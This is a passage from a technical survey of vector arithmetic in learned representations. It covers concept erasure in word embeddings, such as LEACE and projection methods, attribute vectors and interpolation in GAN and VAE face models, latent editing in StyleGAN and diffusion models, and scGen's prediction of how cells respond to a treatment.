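A neutral word w now has w · g = 0, so its dot product with both "grandmother" and "grandfather" is w · ν. "Babysit" had been much closer to "grandmother", and is now equally close to both. The drawback is that this also removes useful differences within a pair, such as the verb sense of "grandfather" (as in grandfathering a regulation), which "grandmother" lacks.

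After the edit, the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%, while accuracy on a standard set of analogies stayed at 57%. The answer to he : doctor :: she : ? changed from "nurse" to "physician". ("Doctor" was still not allowed.)

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also link neutral words to each other. On a scale from "football" to "softball", "receptionist" and "bookkeeper" were among the five occupations nearest "softball". They estimated gender's share of each similarity by recalculating it without the gender direction g, and got 67% for receptionist and softball but only 20% for bookkeeper and softball. After the edit, "receptionist" dropped out of the top five, but "bookkeeper" stayed.

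### Gender among the neighbours

Other words behaved the same way as "bookkeeper". Gonen and Goldberg (2019) pointed out in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most pairs of words are about as similar after projection as before, so words with the same stereotype still lie close together. Similarities change little because projection usually removes only a small part of a vector. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with g was 0.08. For a word with that cosine, projection removes 0.08², or 0.64%, of the squared length.

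They tested the edited news vectors and a second set, from Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, who had trained GloVe to concentrate gender in one coordinate and then dropped it. The tests measured three things:

- how well two automatically formed clusters of the 1,000 most gendered words matched the words' original gender bias;
- how strongly a word's original bias correlated with the share of male-biased words among its neighbours;
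- how accurately a nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words predicted the gender of 4,000 others.

| | news, original | news, edited | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Women's names also remained closer to words for family and the arts, and men's names to words for careers, mathematics and science.

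The clustering test used extreme words, such as "breastfeeding" and "rookie", and some of these would probably group by subject anyway. That doesn't weaken the objection much, because a word's subject is one of the clues to gender. A program that screens job applications could learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs even if none of those words had any component along g.

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. A word's position along a direction can therefore predict a concept well even when other parts of the vector also hold information about that concept.

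### More directions, or a better one

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) searched for the remaining directions automatically. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, projected out the direction it used, trained another classifier on the result, and repeated this 35 times. On GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions found this way reduced it to 54.4%, while removing the offsets of ten hand-picked pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. The clusters also disappeared. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

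Ravfogel and colleagues took this to mean that gender is spread over dozens or even hundreds of directions. Yet *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed fewer of the other words' neighbours. That projection removes the direction between the mean vectors of the two groups of words.

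*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear removal is complete, meaning no linear predictor of the group can beat a constant guess, exactly when all groups have the same mean vector. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, so if the means are equal, every group gets the same average output. For any convex loss, which includes the usual training losses, always guessing that average does at least as well as outputs that vary around it. If the means differ, a predictor whose output changes slightly along the difference between them does better than a constant guess.

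Repeated projection can remove too much. Suppose each word has two numbers, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.5. On average, female words are 1 higher than male words in the first number and no different in the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). A least-squares classifier weights the two numbers in the ratio 1 to −0.5, because the second helps to cancel variation in the first that is unrelated to gender. After the classifier's direction is projected out, the means still differ by (0.2, 0.4). A second round removes the only remaining direction, which leaves no information about the words. Projecting out (1, 0) instead makes the means equal in one step and keeps the second number.

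The method in *LEACE* makes the smallest change that achieves equal means. For two groups, its formula becomes

w′ = w − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(w − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference of means, μ the overall mean and Σ the table of covariances between a vector's entries. In the example, ordinary projection sets the first number to 0, while this formula sets it to half the second number, the best linear guess from what remains. The average squared change falls from 1 to 0.75.

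Smaller edits give more reliable evidence about what a model uses. Removing information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that also equalises the means raised the error to 3.24, presumably by damaging other information. Removing random directions had no effect.

### What equal means leave behind

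The theorem covers less than the word "complete" may suggest. Suppose two female words have values of −1 and 1, and two male words both have a value of 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, but a cut-off at 0.5 still classifies three of the four words correctly, and a rule based on distance from zero classifies all four correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about linear scores that rank examples, and adds that means equalised on one sample may still differ on new data.

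Men and women can also have equal mean vectors overall but different ones within subgroups. *LEACE* includes a test on short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into vectors. Removing gender reduced a profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After the classifier was retrained on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. One likely reason is that gender can be hidden across all biographies and still be detectable among, say, nurses, a problem Ravfogel and colleagues had described.

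An edit hides a concept from every possible classifier only if the edited vectors have the same distribution in every group, not just the same mean. *MUtE* (2026) notes that replacing every vector with one constant would satisfy this condition, so a useful method also has to preserve other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much of that information can survive and gives a method that guarantees perfect removal, but the method works only when the vectors have a finite number of possible values and their distribution is known.

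*LEACE* conjectures that without such knowledge, no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier and leave the rest of the information intact. Earlier nonlinear methods often failed against types of classifier they weren't fitted to. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) reports the best results so far on nonlinear removal. Its method repeatedly uses a classifier to find what to remove, and limits each change to directions in which the vectors of natural inputs vary. The best version equalises the means first.

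## Arithmetic on faces in GANs and autoencoders, 2015–2017

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN called DCGAN on about 350,000 faces from photographs on the web. They then took the latent vectors of some generated faces and calculated

smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

When they ran the generator on the result, it produced a smiling man.

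### Choosing faces by eye

DCGAN had no encoder, and its training faces had no labels, so the only way to find suitable vectors was to generate faces and look through them. The procedure comes down to four steps:

1. Generate faces, and pick three smiling women, three neutral women and three neutral men.
2. Average the three latent vectors in each group.
3. Calculate Y = smiling women − neutral women + neutral men from these averages.
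4. Run the generator on Y, and on eight copies of Y with a little random noise added to every entry.

The results were unstable with one face per term, but Radford and colleagues report that using three gave stable images that agreed with the arithmetic. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes another of their examples, in which men with glasses minus men without glasses plus women without glasses gave a woman with glasses. Doing the same arithmetic on the pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces, because the faces don't line up.

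They also made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and faces looking right. According to the paper, adding different amounts of it to random faces "reliably" turned their heads. This is the closest the paper comes to testing an offset on new cases, since the faces weren't picked for the purpose.

Radford and colleagues' evidence is a small set of pictures. They don't report how many combinations they tried, how often the arithmetic failed, or whether other people would describe the results the same way. In *GANspection*, Ayyubi (2019) repeated the glasses example with released DCGAN weights and got what looked like a woman with glasses, but the images were too poor for him to be sure. He suspected that the published faces were chosen from the best results. He may be right, but his weights came from a model trained on a different set of faces, which could also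 explain the difference. On a later GAN with sharper images, he found clear results for smiles and curly brown hair, again with one picture for each.

### Attribute vectors from labelled photographs

A month after the DCGAN paper, *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version of the arithmetic that starts from photographs. An ordinary VAE tends to produce blurry faces because training compares the original and the decoded image pixel by pixel. The paper's model combines a VAE with a GAN, using one network as both decoder and generator. Training instead compares the two images by their activations in the discriminator.

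They used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses and pale skin. The model learned from the images alone. Only afterwards did they use the labels, to calculate a vector for each attribute:

1. Run the encoder on every photograph to get its latent vector.
2. Calculate v = (mean of the vectors with the attribute) − (mean of the vectors without it).
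3. Add v to the latent vector z of a face, and decode the result.

The vector v is an attribute vector, another difference of means. When Larsen and colleagues added the vector for bangs (a fringe), the new hair matched the colour and texture of the person's existing hair.

Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, varied the amount. They picked 1,000 faces with eyeglasses and 1,000 without, took the difference of means, and did the same for smiling. Then they decoded

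z + αv

for α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. As α rose, a man who wasn't smiling gradually began to smile. Subtracting the same vector removed a woman's smile, and they write that only the shape of her mouth changed. The eyeglasses vector put glasses on a man and a woman, and subtracting it took glasses off. Here too, the evidence is a few rows of pictures. VanRullen and Reddy (2018), in *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks*, later calculated smile and gender vectors in the same way for a study of brain scans.

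The algebra is the same as for DCGAN, since A − B + C is C + (A − B), and A − B is an attribute vector. The two methods need different things, though:

| | DCGAN arithmetic | attribute vectors |
|---|---|---|
| source of examples | generated faces, picked by eye | labelled photographs |
| encoder | not needed | needed |
| faces in each average | 3 | 1,000 in the smile and eyeglasses experiments |
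| what it can edit | generated faces | photographs as well |

The last term in the DCGAN sum averages the latent vectors of three neutral men, so the resulting smiling man isn't a smiling version of any of them. *Generate Identity-Preserving Faces by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes a GAN method that keeps the person's own latent vector and averages only the offset. To close a woman's mouth, the method adds the mean latent vector of several faces with closed mouths to her own and subtracts the mean of several with open mouths.

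An encoder makes it possible to start from a photograph of a real person, but the decoder only approximates that photograph, so some of the likeness is lost even without any arithmetic. A fair comparison is therefore between the edited face and the decoded original rather than the photograph.

### The length of a sum

Averaging three faces partly cancels their individual features, just as averaging ten word pairs does. It also changes the length of the resulting vector. Radford and colleagues don't discuss this change, but a short calculation shows how large it could be.

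Suppose the entries of every latent vector are independent random draws with mean 0 and variance σ². The squared length of a vector with d entries is then about dσ². In a weighted sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, each entry has variance σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …). Minus signs make no difference, because squaring removes them. Compared with a typical latent vector, the sum therefore has a length of about

√(w₁² + w₂² + …)

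| sum | calculation | relative length |
|---|---|---|
| midpoint of two vectors | √(2 × 1/4) | 0.71 |
| A − B + C, one face per term | √3 | 1.73 |
| A − B + C, three faces per term | √(9 × 1/9) | 1.00 |
| one face C, with A and B each averaged over three | √(1 + 6 × 1/9) | 1.29 |

Using three faces per term happens to restore the typical length, while using ten would make the sum too short, at 0.55 times that length.

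Length matters because training uses only vectors from a narrow range of lengths. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the example of a vector of 100 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. Its length is nearly always close to 10, with a standard deviation below 1. The midpoint of two such vectors has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations below the average. Vectors this short almost never occur in training, even though each number is most likely to be near 0, because nearly all 100 numbers would have to be small at once.

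DCGAN drew its numbers from a uniform distribution instead. If they lie between −1 and 1, as in Ayyubi's code, a typical vector has a length of 5.8, and a sum with one face per term has a length of 10. About a third of the entries in that sum fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and the generator was never trained on such values. With three faces per term, only about 8% fall outside it.

The calculation treats the faces as independent draws, but they aren't quite independent, because someone picked them for features they share. The published results also can't be used to separate the effect of length from the effect of cancelling each face's individual features. Rescaling a sum with one face per term to the typical length could separate the two, because it would correct the length but leave the individual features in.

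The same rule estimates how much of an offset could be due to chance. If the faces with and without a smile were random draws that didn't differ on average, the difference between two averages of three faces would still be 0.82 times the typical length. With 1,000 faces on each side, it would be 0.04 times that length. An attribute vector from thousands of labelled photographs should therefore be much less noisy than one from six hand-picked faces.

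### Spherical interpolation

Researchers often move in small steps from one latent vector to another and decode each point, partly to check that a generator hasn't just memorised its training images. The usual straight line between the two vectors passes through points that are too short. White proposed spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which takes a curved path instead. He took the formula from computer animation, where it produces smooth rotations:

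slerp(q₁, q₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] q₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] q₂

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, and t runs from 0 to 1. For q₁ = (10, 0) and q₂ = (0, 10), θ is 90° and both weights at the midpoint are sin 45°, or 0.71. This gives (7.1, 7.1), which has length 10, while the midpoint of the straight line is (5, 5), which has length 7.1. Two random vectors with 100 entries are also usually close to perpendicular, so the example is fairly realistic.

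White showed pairs of DCGAN sequences with the same endpoints. Images near the middle were weak with the straight line but not with slerp. Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*, measured the difference with the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images vary:

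| training images | random vectors | straight-line midpoints | slerp midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 7.90 | 7.12 | 7.89 |
| icons | 3.70 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| bedrooms | 3.90 | 3.57 | 3.90 |
| celebrity faces | 2.05 | 1.71 | 2.04 |

Slerp and straight-line interpolation both weight the two vectors equally at the midpoint, so their midpoints point in the same direction and differ only in length. The drop in the third column must therefore come from length. The straight-line average of four vectors, which has only half the typical length, scored 7% to 29% lower than random vectors.

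For faces, though, Agustsson and colleagues could hardly see a difference between the two methods in side-by-side images, even though the score fell by 17%. They suggest that a model sometimes generalises well enough for the wrong length not to matter. This makes it harder to say how much length contributed to the instability that Radford and colleagues saw with single faces.

Slerp only works between two vectors, and White still used plain addition and subtraction for his analogies. Agustsson and colleagues give a more general correction for normally distributed latents: divide any weighted sum by √(w₁² + w₂² + …), where the w's are the weights. For an analogy with one face per term, the divisor is √3. They report scores for midpoints, not for analogies.

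The problem persists in newer models. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. They recovered the starting noise for pairs of photographs of the same kind of object and generated images from points between the two. A classifier recognised the right kind of object in 3.9% of images made with straight-line interpolation, 64.6% with slerp and 67.4% with a correction like that of Agustsson and colleagues.

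They also showed that a suitable length isn't enough to produce a proper image. A vector with the most likely length but the same number in every entry failed, since random noise never has identical entries. Slerp is still in use. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) applies it in a latent space designed as a sphere, where it gives fairly smooth transitions between the depth maps of two scenes.

### Smiles that change a face's gender

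White ran an online service that added smiles to people's pictures and removed them. He noticed that removing a smile also made faces look more male. The cause was in the labels of CelebA, where women smile more often than men:

| | men | women | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |

Men make up 17/48, or 35%, of the smiling faces, and 25/52, or 48%, of the others. The two averages therefore differ in gender as well as in smiling. Suppose that smiling shifts a latent vector by s on average and being male shifts it by g, whatever the other attribute. The difference of means is then

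v = s + (0.35 − 0.48) g = s − 0.13g

Subtracting v from a face takes away the smile and adds 13% of the shift from female to male. A larger α increases both.

White fixed this by repeating images until the data was balanced across both attributes. If all four groups count equally, men make up half of each average and the g term disappears. This gives the same result as averaging a smile vector calculated from men with one calculated from women. After balancing, removing a smile no longer made the faces in his pictures more male. Radford and colleagues had avoided this problem by hand, since smiling woman − neutral woman compares women only with women.

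He used the same method to separate smiling from having an open mouth. In CelebA, 75% of smiling people have their mouths open, compared with 23% of people who aren't smiling, so, by the calculation above, an ordinary smile vector contains about half of the shift from a closed to an open mouth. With balanced data, he could adjust the two separately.

Larsen and colleagues had already warned that their simple method would have trouble with attributes that usually occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick, and had noticed that being a man went along with having a moustache. Hou and colleagues compared the vectors of 13 attributes and found that the baldness vector correlated positively with those for grey hair and eyeglasses, and negatively with the one for youth. They took this as a sign that the model had captured how attributes relate in real life. These correlations are a drawback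 for editing, because making a young man bald would probably also make him look older.

Balancing works only if the data has labels for the confounding attribute. When White subtracted CelebA's "blurry" vector to sharpen faces, the faces also became brighter, apparently because the people who labelled the photographs were more likely to call dark ones blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White blurred a large set of photographs himself, encoded both versions and subtracted the means. Because both sets contained the same photographs, other differences cancelled out, and the new vector sharpened faces without brightening them. This method doesn't work for smiles, because no simple filter can add a smile to a photograph. Later methods try to separate attributes within the latent space.

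### A picture for every point

The word analogy test has flaws, but it produces a failure rate because the nearest allowed word is either the expected one or wrong. A generator turns every point into an image, including points far from any used in training, so a bad sum gives a distorted or blurry face instead of a wrong answer. Many different faces could also count as a correct "smiling man", and the person judging usually knows what the sum should produce.

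Choosing the starting images in advance removes some of this freedom. For one of his analogy diagrams, White used the first three images of the validation set, to show that he hadn't picked them for their results. He also scored attribute vectors without relying on the pictures, by using them as classifiers. To detect a smile, his classifier encodes a photograph as z, calculates its dot product with the smile vector v, and predicts a smile if the result is high enough. It was right 87% of the time with a VAE and 68% with a GAN that had an encoder, while always answering "not smiling" would be right about 52% of the time. This tests how well v detects an existing smile, so a high score doesn't guarantee that adding v produces a convincing smile and changes nothing else.

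A more direct test would run a separate classifier on the edited images. Larsen and colleagues had trained a network to recognise attributes in generated faces, but they published its scores only for models that take the desired attributes as an input, not for attribute vectors. A full test would also check that the person is still recognisable, because a generator could pass a test for smiling by producing a different, smiling man.

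## Finding and separating directions in later image models

Later work on latent vectors replaced hand-picked faces with classifiers, which can label hundreds of thousands of generated images and then check the edited ones. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used this approach to find directions for age, gender, smiling, eyeglasses and head pose. Their method, InterFaceGAN, works on a GAN that someone else has already trained:

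1. Train a classifier on the labelled CelebA photographs.
2. Generate 500,000 faces from random latent vectors, and let the classifier score them.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Fit a flat boundary between the latent vectors of the two groups, using 70% of them, with as wide a margin as possible.
5. Take the unit vector n at right angles to the boundary, and run the generator on z + αn.

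On the remaining 30%, the boundaries put 95.6% to 100% of faces on the correct side. On the 480,000 faces with less extreme scores, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Part of that drop may come from the classifier, which is less reliable on middle-aged faces, for example.

The latent vectors are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so z · n also follows one, and fewer than one vector in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. When Shen and colleagues moved vectors beyond that distance, the faces stopped looking like the same person.

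### Subtracting one direction from another

Making a face older also tended to make it male. The directions for age and gender have a cosine of 0.49, close to the correlation between the two attributes in the generated faces:

| | cosine between directions | correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
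| pose and smiling | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The cause is the same as for White's smile vector. The training photographs include many older men with glasses, and the generator reproduces that pattern. White balanced the data, while InterFaceGAN corrects the direction itself. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, it projects the second direction out of the first:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

This method removes the gender component only from the edit, so the face keeps its gender, unlike the words that Bolukbasi and colleagues edited. If the attributes vary in straight lines, the latent vector has to move only slightly further to produce the same change in age, about 15% with a cosine of 0.49.

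In the published pictures, the corrected direction made people older without making them male. Shen and colleagues also added glasses while keeping age and gender fixed. They don't give scores for the corrected edits, so the pictures are the only evidence of how well the correction works.

In a longer version of the study, *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) did score ordinary edits, by editing 2,000 generated faces and running the classifier again. With Progressive GAN, an older design, the age edit raised the age score by 0.50 and moved the gender score 0.35 towards male. With StyleGAN, a newer model, it raised the age score by 0.54 and the gender score by only 0.03, but the eyeglasses score by 0.20. The two models were trained on different photographs, so the design may not account for all of the difference.

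A face recognition network then measured how much each edit changed the person's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smile edit changed it least, by 0.24 in Progressive GAN and 0.21 in StyleGAN. The age edit changed it by 0.53 and 0.28, and the gender edit by 0.61 and 0.40.

### StyleGAN's intermediate space

The StyleGAN figures come from a second set of latent vectors inside the model. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, put a small eight-layer mapping network in front of the generator. This network turns the random vector z into another vector of 512 numbers, w, which the generator uses to adjust the strength of its features at every layer.

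Karras and colleagues argue that the extra step helps when some combinations of attributes are missing from the training data. Suppose faces vary only in masculinity and hair length, and the photographs include no men with long hair. In a space with one straight axis for each attribute, one corner would have to stay empty. But z follows a fixed bell curve, which has no empty corner, so the generator has to bend the axes until the existing combinations fill the whole space. A straight step in z can then change both attributes. The distribution of w isn't fixed, so the mapping network can leave the corner empty and keep the axes straighter. They expected training to lead to this, because it should be easier to generate images from separate attributes.

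To test the idea, they fitted a flat boundary for each of 40 attributes and measured how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side a face was on. They combined the results into one score, where 1 would be perfect and higher is worse:

| generator | vectors tested | separability score |
|---|---|---|
| traditional | z | 10.78 |
| traditional with mapping network | z | 170.29 |
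| traditional with mapping network | w | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN without mapping network | z | 9.88 |
| StyleGAN with mapping network | w | 3.79 |

The mapping network seems to matter more than the rest of the new design. Without it, StyleGAN scores only slightly better than the traditional generator. Adding it to the traditional generator greatly improves the scores in w but makes the random vectors z far harder to separate.

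But w doesn't separate everything. Shen and colleagues found that making a StyleGAN face older could still add glasses. Their correction didn't help because the directions for age and eyeglasses were already almost at right angles, which left hardly anything to subtract. Apparently the age direction also added glasses. The direction that best separates faces with glasses from faces without them need not be the only one that adds glasses, much as gender remained in word vectors after Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction.

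Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, went one step further into the generator. In StyleGAN2, the model's successor, each layer converts w into separate strengths for its features, 9,088 numbers in all. Many of these control one visible thing each. For example, separate numbers control whether an ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring. On a measure of how nearly each number captures a single attribute, z scored 0.31, w 0.54 and these strengths 0.75, out of a maximum of 1. (The measure looks at one number at a time, so it would also give a low score to a space with clean directions that run diagonally across its axes.)

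Wu and colleagues looked for the entries for an attribute such as grey hair by comparing the mean of 10 to 30 examples with the mean of all generated faces and picking the entries that differed most consistently. This again uses a difference of means, but to select a few entries instead of adding the whole vector.

### Directions without labels

All these methods start from an attribute that someone has named. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead found directions first and then looked at what they do. They ran many random z vectors through StyleGAN's mapping network and calculated the principal components of the resulting w vectors. The first component is the direction along which these vectors vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. To edit an image, they added some amount of a component to its w. The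 same calculation on z would be useless, because z is drawn from a standard bell curve, which varies equally in every direction.

BigGAN has no w, so Härkönen and colleagues calculated the components from activations in an early layer and used regression to find the matching directions in z.

In every model they tried, large changes in shape and viewpoint were limited to roughly the first 20 components. When they fixed the first eight components of a generated cat and randomised the other 504, the pose stayed about the same while the cat's appearance changed. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost nothing stayed constant.

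A component can still mix several attributes. One of the first three components for faces combined head rotation with gender. Adding it only at StyleGAN's first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender, since early layers mostly control layout and later ones colour and texture. Making a car sportier still put it on an open road, probably because advertisements show sports cars that way, and an extreme "male" edit seemed to put the person in front of a microphone. Some edits had no effect on certain faces; for example, the wrinkle edit did not add wrinkles to a child's face.

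Principal components need not match single attributes. If two independent attributes cause equal amounts of variation, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane captures that variation equally well, including diagonal ones that mix the two. Independent component analysis uses the shape of the distribution to choose among these pairs. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits could be heavy mixtures of attributes, and that using independent components instead improved the edits.

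### How far a generator can go

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, chose edits that a computer can perform on any image, such as zooming, shifting and changing the brightness. This gave them a correct answer to compare with. They searched for the vector w that minimises the average difference between

G(z + αw) and edit(G(z), α)

where G is the generator and α is the size of the edit. For zooming, the second image is simply an enlarged crop of the original. They needed no labels, and a single vector served all 1,000 of BigGAN's categories.

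The edits worked up to a point. A Persian cat grew as α increased, but then stopped growing. Shifting could move an object's most common position from the centre to between 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. Jahanian and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is higher when they differ more. FID rose sharply for vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels, and also rose beyond an eightfold zoom.

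The limits depended on the category. The same colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and it could redden a jellyfish but not a goldfinch. Jahanian and colleagues suspected that this reflected the variety in the training photographs, so across 100 categories they compared how much each property varied in the photographs with how far they could shift it in generated images. Laptops, for example, appeared at many sizes in the photographs and were easier to resize than robins.

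| correlation with variety in the photographs | brightness | horizontal shift | vertical shift | zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight path | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| curved path | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On a curved path, a small network computes each step from the current latent vector. Curved paths came closer to the requested zoom, but straight ones gave more realistic images.

With straight paths, the correlations account for only 8% to 35% of the differences between categories, so variety is not the only limit. A small experiment gives more direct evidence that variety matters. Jahanian and colleagues trained DCGAN on handwritten digits, with and without shifted, zoomed and rotated copies. Adding the copies let them transform the generated digits further before the images broke up. The same approach failed on small colour photographs. The training data also doesn't set a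 strict boundary, since StyleGAN could produce green faces although its training photographs contain none.

### Editing a diffusion model's bottleneck

*Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) points out that diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion have a separate latent space for each of the many small steps in which they remove noise, whereas a GAN has one vector that determines the image. In 2022, Mingi Kwon, Jaeseok Jeong and Youngjung Uh proposed instead editing the activations of the denoiser, a U-Net that compresses the noisy image through a series of layers and then expands it again. They edited the activations h at the narrowest point, the bottleneck.

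At each step the denoiser estimates the noise ε in the current image x. Let a be the current share of the clean image in the mixture and b the slightly larger share after the step (both as squared weights). The program first estimates the clean image, then adds back a smaller amount of noise:

P = (x − √(1 − a) ε) / √a

next image = √b P + √(1 − b) ε

Adding a vector Δh at the bottleneck changes ε by some amount δ. Because ε appears in both terms, the next image changes by

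[√(1 − b) − √b √(1 − a) / √a] δ

If a is 0.50 and b is 0.55, this is (0.67 − 0.74)δ, or −0.07δ, so the two effects almost cancel. Kwon and his colleagues used the edited ε only in P and kept the original ε in the second term, which makes the change −0.74δ, about ten times as large. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that edits also work with the edited ε in both terms but have less effect, as the calculation would suggest. It also shows that adding a difference vector at the bottleneck can make a face smile.

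Kwon and his colleagues trained a small extra network to produce Δh from a pair of text descriptions, one for the original image and one for the target, instead of subtracting averages. When *CASL* (2026) used the method for comparison, training the network took 100 images.

The bottleneck determines most of an image's high-level content but not the whole image, so it is not a full replacement for a GAN's latent vector. Studies also disagree about how stable it is from one step to the next. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) found that a carefully trained vector for one concept can work across steps, but that activations taken directly from the bottleneck are noisy and inconsistent. Yet in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), which uses the bottleneck to imitate painters, the activations for different artists' styles formed groups that stayed well apart at all four noise levels shown. Both findings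 could be right, since groups can stay separate even when individual activations are noisy.

### Concept algebra

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, worked with the denoiser's output instead. Up to a scaling factor, the estimated noise is the model's score, the direction of the small change to the noisy image that would most increase the logarithm of its probability. If two concepts contribute separate factors to that probability, the logarithm turns these factors into separate terms, as it did for the attributes in Korchinski and colleagues' model of word vectors.

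Wang and colleagues treat a concept such as sex or artistic style as a subspace, a set of directions rather than a single one. To find it, they compare the scores for prompts that differ only in that concept. Let Π be the projection onto the subspace. The edited score is then

s_edit = s_original − Π s_original + Π s_new

For example, if the original prompt is "a portrait of a mathematician", the new prompt is "a woman" and the subspace is the one for sex, the formula takes the part of the score that concerns sex from the new prompt and the rest from the original. The program recalculates the score at every denoising step, so no single vector has to work for the whole process. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method with example images from Stable Diffusion.

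### Stronger edits and their side effects

Prompts alone give people limited control. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) describes a user study in which the steerability of text-to-image models was "consistently poor". Adding directions gives another kind of control, but recent measurements show a familiar drawback. *MidSteer* (2026) includes a test of CASteer, an earlier steering method, on replacing violence with peace. The first four columns below show how well the images match each word, and the last shows the FID for nature prompts, which the edit should not affect.

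| strength | violence prompts: "violence" | violence prompts: "peace" | peace prompts: "violence" | peace prompts: "peace" | nature prompts: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.8 | 49.7 | 51.4 | 63.5 | – |
| 1 | 60.5 | 50.1 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 55.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 56.0 | 52.1 | 70.5 |

At strength 5, images for violent prompts matched "peace" better than "violence". The nature images matched "nature" almost as well as before (62.3 compared with 62.8), but their FID had nearly tripled since strength 1, indicating a growing change in the images that a test of how well they matched the prompt would have missed.

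More surprisingly, the images from peaceful prompts became more violent. One possible explanation is that the edit subtracts β times each activation's component along the direction from peace to violence, which multiplies that component by 1 − β. If β is above 1, the component changes sign for both violent and peaceful images, so the two concepts trade places. Adding the same vector to every activation would not swap them.

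### Predicting how cells respond

In biology, researchers can check the result of the arithmetic against an experiment. Mohammad Lotfollahi, Alexander Wolf and Fabian Theis introduced scGen in 2019 to predict how a type of cell responds to a treatment when the only treated cells in the data are of other types. scGen trains a VAE on the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, calculates the attribute vector for treatment as a difference of means, and adds it to each untreated cell of the new type. Before taking the means, it balances the cell types in the treated and untreated groups, as White balanced men and women.

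The main test applied interferon-β, a protein that triggers defences against viruses, to seven types of human blood cell. Lotfollahi and his colleagues left out the treated cells of one type, predicted their gene activity, and compared the prediction with the real data. Average gene activity matched closely, including for genes that respond strongly, such as ISG15. The team also reported that its predictions were better than those from the same arithmetic on raw gene activity or its principal components.

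Most genes hardly respond to a treatment, so a prediction can match the results closely across all genes without capturing the treatment's effect. For example, suppose the variance of the changes across genes is 5% of the variance of the genes' ordinary activity levels, and the changes are independent of those levels. Predicting no change at all would then give a squared correlation of 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Measuring the match on the genes that respond is a better test, and so is comparing the results with those of simple predictions.

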